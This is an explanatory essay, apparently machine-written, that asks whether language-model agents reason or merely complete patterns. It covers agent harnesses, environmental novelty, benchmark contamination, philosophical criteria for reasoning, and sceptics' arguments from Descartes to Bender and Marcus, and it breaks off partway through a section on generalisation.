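# Whether AI agents reason or complete patterns, and how they handle unexpected situations

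## How language-model agents work and what makes a situation unexpected

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by running a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a command line carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work at a command line, gives an example of an unexpected situation. An agent told to produce a file usually writes it to a directory named /workspace, which has always accepted new files. This time the directory is read-only, and the command fails. The instruction and the check that decides whether the agent succeeded have not changed, and the agent could still do the job by restoring write access. But first it has to notice that something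 is wrong, work out what, and drop a plan that used to work.

Cases like this matter to the dispute about whether agents reason or complete patterns. Sceptics hold that an agent completes patterns. On their view, it produces an output because the input resembles something in its training, so it does well when there is a resemblance and fails when there isn't, whereas people reason through unfamiliar situations. The read-only directory seems like a good test of the difference, but whether it is one depends on how agents work and on what "unexpected" means.

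### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, such as "un", "believ" and "able". Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the model as a function:

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V)

Here V is a fixed vocabulary of tokens, V^Fin is the set of all finite sequences of them, and Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over V. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. To write a sentence, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text.

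*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines the stages in which a model's parameters get their values. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of web pages, books and articles, and each error slightly changes the parameters. Fine-tuning then uses thousands to millions of labelled examples, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a score determines which kinds become more likely. In the version that uses human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and a second model trained on those rankings supplies the score.

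Another version replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way on command-line tasks. The model made sixteen attempts at each task, and an attempt earned the full reward only if a script confirmed success. The algorithm then made the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The reward did not measure likeness to human writing. One premise of the sceptics' argument, the training premise, is that learning to predict text instils only the statistical regularities of that text. This describes pre-training well enough, but it needs an extra step to cover a model that has also earned rewards for results. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to these later stages of training.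 A sceptic can reply that reinforcement learning only selects among habits the model acquired in pre-training, and the form of the reward does not settle whether that is true.

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can work like scratch paper. The length of the chain varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one visual puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Reinforcement learning also affects word choice. In examples from *ReMiT* (2026), a model trained this way gave much higher probability to connectives such as "First", "But" and "So" than a version that had only been fine-tuned.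 More connectives make the text look like reasoning, but they are weak evidence about whether the steps help produce the answer.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns text into actions, and the read-only directory example follows the same steps. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a structured request to run a command that writes the file. The software runs the command, the operating system blocks it, and the software appends the error message to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool request, which ends the turn.

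Codex includes the full history in each request, so the model's information about the directory comes from the record in its prompt. The context window limits the size of that record. It is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version. If that version omits the error message, the agent could well try the same directory again an hour later. This would look like a failure to learn to an outside observer, but the cause would be that the error message was no longer in the prompt.

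The software around the model is called the harness, and Liu gives the popular formula "agent = model + harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential, because a system without one answers once and stops, which makes it a generator rather than an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what else a harness decides, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how observations come back and when the run may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) claims that the harness, rather than the model, determines what an agent can perceive. This is true of the information that reaches the model, but too strong as a claim about how the model interprets it. Still, a harness that reports "command failed" and discards the reason would leave even a very good model guessing what went wrong. Changing the harness can improve performance substantially.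 Chollet and colleagues verified one that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of abstract puzzles from 31% to 54%.

### Unexpected to whom

Singh and colleagues define environmental novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work, while the goal stays the same and remains achievable. They call the drop in success from the original task to the changed one the "adaptation gap". Whether a change counts as novel therefore depends on the agent's strategy. For example, making /workspace read-only breaks the plan of an agent that writes there but doesn't affect one that writes elsewhere.

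Whether a situation is unexpected also depends on experience. A system administrator has met read-only directories many times and would deal with this one without much thought. An agent whose practice tasks all ran in freshly built environments may never have had to act on one, even if its pre-training text contains many complaints about them. Conversely, someone who has never used a command line would find the error message baffling, while the model has probably read its exact wording thousands of times. So anyone who claims that agents fail at things that would not trouble a person needs to specify what experience that person has.

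Whether a situation is unexpected also depends on the harness, because the harness is part of the system that has the experience. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that rewording the description of a game, leaving out its images or adding a new way to run commands gives the agent a different environment, even when the underlying task is identical. Two laboratories can therefore present a model with different situations even when both describe their tests as using the same model on the same task.

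In some unexpected situations, only surface details are new. Singh and colleagues asked agents to count the lines marked ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files, then stored the same logs in a different text encoding, UTF-16 instead of UTF-8. A person who opened the files in a text editor would probably not have noticed the change, but UTF-16 puts extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. The two runs illustrate a contrast but do not rank the models.

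A situation can also be unexpected because it combines familiar parts in a new way. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games played on a grid of coloured cells, each with at least six levels. The first level teaches the basic interaction. Later levels are hard because the player must combine what earlier levels introduced separately.

A rule can change while the agent is relying on it. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid game in which an agent collects key fragments and leaves through a door. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" variable can switch, changing how reliably moves work and how much energy they use. Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities drift, so the same command may go wrong more often than before even though the map looks the same. What the agent correctly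 learned about its moves in the first 25 steps may therefore no longer hold later in the game.

The goal itself may be unknown. The file-writing agent is told exactly what to deliver, even if the directory causes problems. A player of the ARC-AGI-3 games receives no instructions or stated objective, and must act to find out what counts as winning.

The last kind of unexpected situation is an event that nobody listed in advance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates known unknowns, such as an unseen photograph of a cat for a program that sorts cats from dogs, from unknown unknowns, which the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of his examples is the coffee test he credits to Wozniak, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Nobody can list everything that might be odd about the kitchen. The water may be off, or the coffee may be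 in a mislabelled tin. The ability to handle such events is hard to test, because any event a tester writes down has been anticipated by someone. Singh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a model read successful runs, extract the assumptions those runs depended on and break one of them. The surprises therefore come from the agent's own habits rather than a ready-made list.

### Distribution shift and the grades of generalisation

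Machine learning researchers call much of this distribution shift. A system is trained on inputs from one distribution, P, and later receives inputs from a different distribution, Q. P, the training distribution, is the range of situations the system was trained on and how often each occurred. This definition covers only changes in inputs, but when the weather switches in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, the consequences of a given move change too.

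Under this definition, a system may still do perfectly well on Q. The sceptics' limit premise is the stronger claim that a system relying on statistical regularities succeeds only where a situation resembles its training data. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as resemblance. A read-only directory and a full disk produce different error messages, but the remedy for both is to write the file somewhere else. If that kind of similarity counts, very little falls outside a large model's training distribution, and the premise may rule nothing out.

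Chollet's 2019 paper offers a finer scale. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position and so never meets anything uncertain. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution after training on many examples from it, as the cat-and-dog program does. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the creators did not foresee. The coffee-making robot is an example. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems of 2019 arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and that humans, possibly with some other intelligent species, were the only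 example of extreme generalisation.

Chollet distinguishes a situation that is new to the system from one that is new to both the system and its developer. Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 training tasks altered so that something the usual strategy needs no longer works. An agent that has practised on thousands of such tasks and then recovers from a read-only directory is handling a known unknown. An agent whose developers never considered such failures might deserve more credit for typing the same commands.

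Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. His definition instead measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, taking into account how hard the new tasks are to learn from that starting point. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

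*ARC-AGI-3* measures how efficiently a player acquires skill by counting the actions needed to solve a game on first contact and comparing the count with that of humans. Internal reasoning does not count as action, so a model could think for 138,000 tokens between moves and still score as efficient. Someone concerned with computing cost would have chosen a different measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient skill acquisition covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. The narrower definition is enough for judging how agents handle unexpected situations.

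### Why novelty is hard to establish

Anyone who has the training photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs can check whether a test picture is among them. This check is harder for a model trained on much of the internet. Many developers do not publish their training data, and even when the data is available, a test problem is difficult to find because it may be worded differently there.

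Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for it in Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Besides exact copies, they searched for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test problem but contain everything needed to solve it. If the test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a differently written function in the training data that does the same job is a semantic duplicate. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data, using a similarity measure to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for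 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. All the published filtering methods they tried, combined, removed only about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

To measure the effect on scores, they then trained models on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and tested them on the other half. With these duplicates mixed into the training data at a realistic rate, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, though the evidence for this is weaker because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the test they compared with MuSR. The rise within MuSR means that proving a question appears nowhere in the training data does not show that it is unfamiliar to the model, since the data may contain closely related questions.

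Keeping a test's questions private doesn't prevent a model from being familiar with the format. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them, and official scoring uses private questions. The puzzles present coloured grids to a model as arrays of numbers. When Chollet and colleagues checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The format was plainly more familiar to the model than to the people who took the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could increase this familiarity by having a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over, until little is left to adapt to at test time. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with the first two ARC tests, but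 they cannot say whether anyone intended it or how much it raised the scores.

Contamination therefore makes a high score ambiguous. The model may have generalised broadly, or it may have generalised only locally, from many similar training examples, on tasks the testers thought were new to it. Contamination does not prove that the model would have failed without those examples.

Test designers have two partial ways to check whether a situation is new. The ARC-AGI-3 team compared its games by asking whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This measures how far the games are from each other, but not how far they are from a model's training data. Singh and colleagues run the old solution in the altered environment and keep the task only if that solution fails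 and an adapted one succeeds. This establishes that the situation is new relative to a strategy, but the model may still have read about such situations, since advice on text encodings is common online. An agent that recovers in such a task has shown that it can revise a plan, but not that it can leave its training distribution, so its success is weak evidence against the limit premise.

### Three questions

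Arguments about agents tend to merge three questions. The first is how well agents handle unexpected situations, as measured by success rates under stated conditions. The second is whether their behaviour comes from reasoning, pattern completion or some mixture. The third is whether how well they perform shows which process they use.

A person's performance usually lets us infer the process behind it. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet observes, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely call them intelligent. A machine may instead have acquired the skill from a programmer's rules or an enormous number of practice games, so the same play doesn't support that conclusion. Failure is also hard to interpret, since an agent may have reasoned well from a prompt that had lost a crucial line. It can also be unclear whose process a result reflects.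 *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes agency to the coupling of a model with its harness, not to the model alone. If so, a good result may owe as much to the engineers who arranged the context as to the model's reasoning.

GPT-5.4-mini counted the log lines correctly in one run, but its counts of 4, 3 and 8 reveal little about how it got them. The model may have doubted the zeros, formed a hypothesis about the bytes and tested it. It could also have reached the same counts by following a pattern from its training data, which may contain hundreds of forum threads where a search finds nothing and somebody replies that the file is in UTF-16.

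## What separates reasoning from pattern completion

Whether GPT-5.4-mini reasoned its way to the log counts or followed a familiar pattern depends on what counts as each. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several marks of reasoning, mostly with people in mind. Four are relevant here: taking, generality, transfer and revision. Applying them to the same case often gives different results.

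### Four criteria of reasoning

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) proposes a "taking condition": to infer a conclusion, a person must take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. For example, a person wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, knows that rain wets the streets and concludes that the streets are wet. But one thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian imagines a depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" routinely triggers the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The man isn't inferring, because he doesn't take his fun to support the claim about suffering.

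It is hard to say what taking consists of. If it is a further belief, that the premises support the conclusion, and that belief works as another premise, the person needs yet another belief to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. If taking means following a rule of inference, the person seemingly has to grasp what the rule demands, notice that its conditions hold and conclude that they must act, and that last step is itself an inference. Boghossian ended up treating rule-following as unanalysable, but he is more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). There he suggests that some steps simply strike people as valid, and that a general intention can guide behaviour without inference, as when a tennis player means to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left. Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition, and Smithies,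 in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

Boghossian also denies that machines infer, but his reason is that nobody holds a machine responsible for its conclusions. By that standard, an agent could solve every problem a person can and still infer nothing, so the standard doesn't help predict what the agent will do when a directory turns out to be read-only. A more useful version of taking requires that a thinker's conclusions change when the support for them changes. Someone who concludes from rain that the streets are wet will stop doing so on learning that the streets are under a roof, whereas the depressive would have his gloomy thought whatever he learned about the relation between fun and suffering.

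Generality means applying a rule regardless of what fills its slots. The classic argument for it comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. A traveller with a phrase book lacks it, and could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that inference is systematic too. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, and that the mind has an operation that detaches one part from the rest regardless of what the parts are about.

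Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the links between them. Language models descend from such networks. In the networks they criticized, the unit for "P and Q" shares no parts with the unit for "P and Q and R", so a network could learn to infer P from one but not the other. They accepted that somebody might build a network without such gaps, but asked what would guarantee this. Training may be part of the answer, since McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report symbolic structure in networks that nobody designed to have it.

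Transfer is success on problems unlike earlier ones, and Chollet's scale of generalisation, from local to extreme, measures its extent. Transfer is easily confused with generality, which is the ability to apply one rule to any number of new cases. A system can have that ability and still fail when a problem requires a different rule.

Revision means giving up a belief when evidence goes against it. Boghossian's definition of inference includes revision because he borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's idea of reasoning as a "change in view", which can remove beliefs as well as add them. He also discusses two animals described by Hilary Kornblith. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet as if it were a fly will keep snapping at later pellets. A piping plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns from experience that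 the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behavior as reasoning, but Boghossian doesn't, because he doubts that the bird could have done otherwise. The plover's kind of learning is what matters for an agent. An agent that tries a second directory after the first one fails has changed its action, but it has revised a belief only if it also stops relying on the first directory in later steps.

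### From recall to rules

Pattern completion also comes in grades, which the sum 37 + 25 can illustrate. The lowest grade is verbatim recall, where a system has encountered "37 + 25 = 62" and reproduces it. The next is surface association, where the system produces something that tends to go with the input, perhaps a number near sixty because similar-looking sums usually come out there. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives the example of a system that infers a knocked-over glass may break simply because "glass" and "break" often occur together. The third grade is an abstract template with slots, which might encode the fact that any number ending in 7 plus any number ending in 5 ends in 2. At the highest grade, the system executes a learned procedure: it adds the right-hand column, writes a digit, carries if necessary and moves left until no digits remain. The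 system still relies on resemblance to recognise the input as a sum, but the procedure works on numbers it has never encountered.

A pattern starts to look like a rule once its slots can be filled with anything of the right type. A template that works for common numbers but fails for rare ones still relies partly on association. Boghossian would require more, because he distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to it. Someone who answers an email at once follows the rule "answer emails immediately" only if they reply because of the rule, not just because they happen to be at their desk. Nor can any finite amount of behaviour settle which rule a system follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person follows an ordinary rule of logic rather than one that differs from it only in cases too large for the person to work through.

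A system's errors are a rougher but more practical guide to whether it is reasoning. If it fails more often as sums get longer, it may be executing a procedure with limited memory. If it fails on unusual numbers in sums of the same length, it is more likely relying on association. Long sums are also rarer in training data, though, so association could cause failures on them too.

A single system can contain both a general rule and memorised answers. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A network could form a general method for such sums and still do worse on new ones, because memorised answers interfered with the method until further training removed them. A wrong answer may therefore come from association even when the network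 also contains a rule.

### Four hard cases

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an imaginary team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party's remarks all make sense. A machine holds the list on tape. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the examiner replies, it finds the conversations that open with all three lines, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly on any subject for an hour.

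The tape would have to be very long. Block starts from an old estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block mentions a smaller design, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the examiner might say. Only the examiner's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, but with the same figures the tree still has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could hold fewer than 10^9 such conversations stored letter by letter. So a model that talks sensibly about arbitrary subjects cannot be retrieving whole conversations and must build its replies from smaller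 pieces, though these might still be associations or templates.

The machine's size doesn't undermine Block's argument, because he needs only its logical possibility to refute the idea that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If Block is right, behaviour alone cannot show that a system meets any of the four criteria. His machine appears to apply rules to any content, handle new topics and change its mind when the examiner corrects it, but only because the programmers wrote those conversations down. As with the phrase book, anyone could delete the entries about Granny's cat without affecting those about Uncle Arthur's.

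Unlike Block's machine, a pocket calculator has generality, up to the size of its display. It can multiply 48,613 by 792, although its designers never thought of that product, by using the same operations it uses for every other pair of numbers. But it has no transfer, because it cannot solve problems outside its fixed operations, and it cannot revise anything in response to evidence.

A chess master in a blitz game has a few seconds for each move. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite research suggesting that many expert skills rest on large, fast recognition memories, so a good move may occur to the master because the position resembles others. Whether this involves taking is open to dispute. Boghossian holds that even quick, automatic inferences involve tacitly taking premises to support conclusions, but he excludes processes that run entirely outside a person's control, and a blitz move could be one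 of these. The master can usually give a reason for the move afterwards. In his earlier paper, Boghossian says such explanations may be very good evidence of a person's reasons but don't make them the reasons. The same caution applies to an agent that explains its own actions. Transfer is partial, since most positions are new in detail but familiar in kind. Revision is clearer, because a master will normally drop a plan when it meets an unexpected reply.

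The last case is a pupil who adds by carrying digits without knowing why carrying works. Boghossian counts people as inferring if they can see that a conclusion follows, even if they don't know the principle that makes it follow. The pupil has generality too, but the missing understanding matters for transfer. If a teacher explains that in base eight the digits stop at 7, and asks for 37 + 25, a pupil who knows that carrying bundles a full group into the next column will bundle in eights and write 64. One who has only the routine will probably carry at ten and write 62. The routine is a good rule, but it fails here because it works only in base ten.

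| Case | Taking | Generality | Transfer | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | No | In appearance only | In appearance only | In appearance only |
| Pocket calculator | No | Yes, within its display | No | No |
| Chess master at blitz | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Pupil who carries by rote | Yes, without knowing why | Yes | Little | Corrects slips, not the method |

Generality is having an abstract rule, and transfer is coping with unfamiliar situations. The calculator and the pupil both have much more generality than transfer, so the sceptics need to support their premise that people cope with situations unlike any they have met because they reason by abstract rules and models of the world. Understanding why the rule works is what helps with the base-eight sum, and that understanding looks more like a model of how numbers group than like another rule.

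### When an error counts against ability

A person who knows how to carry digits in addition may still get a sum wrong when tired. Cognitive scientists explain this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" but slips because of a lapse in attention or memory. People often do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn take this as a reason to believe that people already had the ability, since none of these aids teaches them anything new about their language.

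Firestone uses two examples to show how the distinction can help reveal a hidden ability or confirm that one is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead measured how long babies looked at objects, the babies stared longer at ones that seemed to float than at ones resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

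Firestone argues that machines deserve the same treatment. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions. Their definition doesn't mention hidden knowledge, so it avoids the possible objection that attributing such knowledge to a machine already treats it as a person. They complain that researchers readily infer a lack of competence from a model's failures but are slow to infer competence from its successes.

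Unfair test conditions affect results. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test items. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. Denying a model a chain of thought is rather like taking away a student's pen and paper, and can be unfair in a similar way.

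*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. A model might assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" and still pick the wrong one when asked which is better English. This division is sensible for studying grammar, but it is less useful to someone who depends on an agent, because knowledge that never affects the agent's actions doesn't help it complete a task.

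Anyone can defend the claim that a person or a model has an ability by blaming each failure on some obstacle. The babies and the chimpanzee suggest a way to test this defense, which is to identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. If an agent keeps writing to a read-only directory because its harness deleted the error message, restoring the message should fix the problem. If the agent still writes to that directory, the missing message doesn't explain the failure.

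People should have to meet the same standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people who got an everyday reasoning problem wrong tended to get it wrong again on a second showing, whereas inattention would produce scattered errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that some of a model's errors should count for less if interference inside the model keeps it from showing what it knows, but that people's errors should count too if their performance is closer to their competence than linguists have assumed.

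### Whether the two notions are rivals

An older view holds that reasoning is made of pattern completion rather than being an alternative to it. Studdiford and Lupyan trace this view to Howard Margolis, who wrote in 1990 that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues", and to David Rumelhart and colleagues, who in 1986 described networks that settle on a response to the whole of an input at once. Adding numbers by hand shows how this could work. A pupil sees 7 and 5, recalls 12, writes down the 2, notes the 1 to carry, and moves to the next column. Each step is simple recall, and its result becomes a cue for the next step. Together the steps form a procedure that can add numbers nobody has added before. An agent that reads its own chain of thought, or the output of its last command, could build procedures in the same way.

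Studdiford and Lupyan think it makes sense for people to reason this way, because everyday problems are open-ended and details that a logician would ignore often matter to the answer. People struggle when a task requires ignoring such details, as in arithmetic or formal logic, and often turn to diagrams or written methods for help. Studdiford and Lupyan don't conclude that people lack abstract models of the world, since someone who makes such an error can also step back and recognise it.

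If this view is right, evidence that a model completes patterns does not show that it isn't reasoning. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a process can have different properties from its steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point about the computers of their day, whose circuits were active in parallel almost everywhere, although most of their programs ran one step at a time. They were willing to accept that a network might implement a system of rules, as long as nobody treated a description of the network as a replacement for a description of the rules. The sceptics' argument also depends on the distinction. If every learned procedure counts as pattern completion, then so does the pupil's arithmetic. The limit premise, that such systems succeed only where a situation resembles their training data, is then either false or also true of people.

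The grades also lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. In the log-file task, an agent with a template for UTF-16 would recognise the zero bytes between the letters and convert the file. If the file instead used a newly invented encoding, with a different meaningless byte after each letter, an agent with only the template would probably go back to reporting counts of zero. An agent that could work out the encoding from the bytes would still count 4, 3 and 8.

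## The argument that agents only complete patterns

Sceptics would expect the agent to report zeros for the invented encoding. Their reasons go beyond that one test and start from the way developers train language models. Few sceptics state the whole argument in one place, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The training premise: training to predict text instils only the statistical regularities of that text.
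2. The limit premise: a system that relies on such regularities succeeds only where a situation resembles its training data.
3. The human premise: people reason by abstract rules and models of the world, and so cope with situations unlike any they have met.
4. The failure premise: agents fail under changes that would not trouble a person.

Conclusion: agents built on language models complete patterns and do not reason, so they will fail in unexpected situations that people would get through.

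The training and limit premises together imply that agents will fail in unfamiliar situations, and the failure premise is that they do. The argument also depends on the human premise, because the failures would prove little if people failed in the same situations.

Each premise needs different evidence. For the training premise, the evidence is what researchers find inside trained models. For the limit premise, it is how models handle games with unstated rules, open questions in mathematics and altered versions of familiar problems. For the human premise, it is experiments on people. The failure premise needs tests in which someone changes an agent's working environment, and a fair comparison with people.

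The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in its first two premises. The small networks that learned clock arithmetic held both memorised answers and a general method at the same time, so one system can learn both surface regularities and rules. A sceptic could weaken "only" to "mostly", but could then no longer use the argument to predict which unexpected situations an agent will fail in.

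### Descartes, the octopus and the parrot

The argument is older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and behaved like people, and proposed two tests for telling them apart from real people. The first test was conversation. A machine might cry out that it was hurt when touched in a particular place, but it could not arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it. The second was the range of things it could do. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, which would show that they acted "solely from the disposition of their organs". Descartes argued that reason is "an universal instrument", while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, and that no machine could have enough arrangements to handle every situation in life.

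This is a counting argument, and it works well against a machine like Block's, whose tape would need an entry for every conversation. It works less well against a mechanism that covers many cases with one arrangement, such as the mechanical calculators that appeared a few years after the *Discourse* and could add numbers their makers had never thought of.

Descartes also denied that doing a task well is evidence of reason. He noted that some animals outdo people at particular tasks but show no skill at others, and that a clock keeps time better than anyone can. This standard treats a machine's failures as evidence that it doesn't reason while ignoring its successes. Anything with mixed abilities, including people, would find that standard hard to meet.

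In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing Towards NLU*, which argued from the training data instead. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, gives their central claim as "language meaning cannot be learned from form alone". Form is the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning is the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to convey. In their thought experiment, A and B live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen land, but it learns to predict B's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it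 cannot help.

Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus is very intelligent, so it fails because it lacks information, not because it reasons badly. Their argument therefore supports one form of the training premise, that a model cannot learn what its data leave out. It is less clear how much the data leave out for an agent that works at a command line, where its surroundings are mostly text. When the agent tries to write a file, it finds out whether the file appeared, whereas the octopus never saw what its messages did on the island.

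A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, introduced the term "stochastic parrot", which became widely used. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely those forms are to occur together and not on what they mean. They argued that the text it produces isn't based on any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that readers find the text coherent because they imagine a speaker behind it. Most of the paper is about bias, abuse and other harms, and it doesn't discuss agents. Bender came closer to the present dispute in an interview with Tech Brew, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), where she said the technology is "about pattern recognition", with the training data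 as the source of the patterns.

Bender has since gone further. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a campus report of a lecture, quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". This cannot be literally true. Someone guessing the sum of two eight-digit numbers would succeed about once in 180 million tries, so a model that often gets such sums right is not guessing. More charitably, she may mean that nothing in the process aims at truth, so correct answers are a by-product of imitating text that happens to be correct. That position is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect correct answers to be rare.

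### Generalisation and planning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases his version of the argument on how neural networks generalise, so it doesn't need a theory of meaning. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (2025), he traces the argument to his 1998 work. He says neural networks generalise within the range of their training data, but their generalisations "tend to break down outside that distribution". This is a weaker form of the limit premise, with "tend to" in place of "only".

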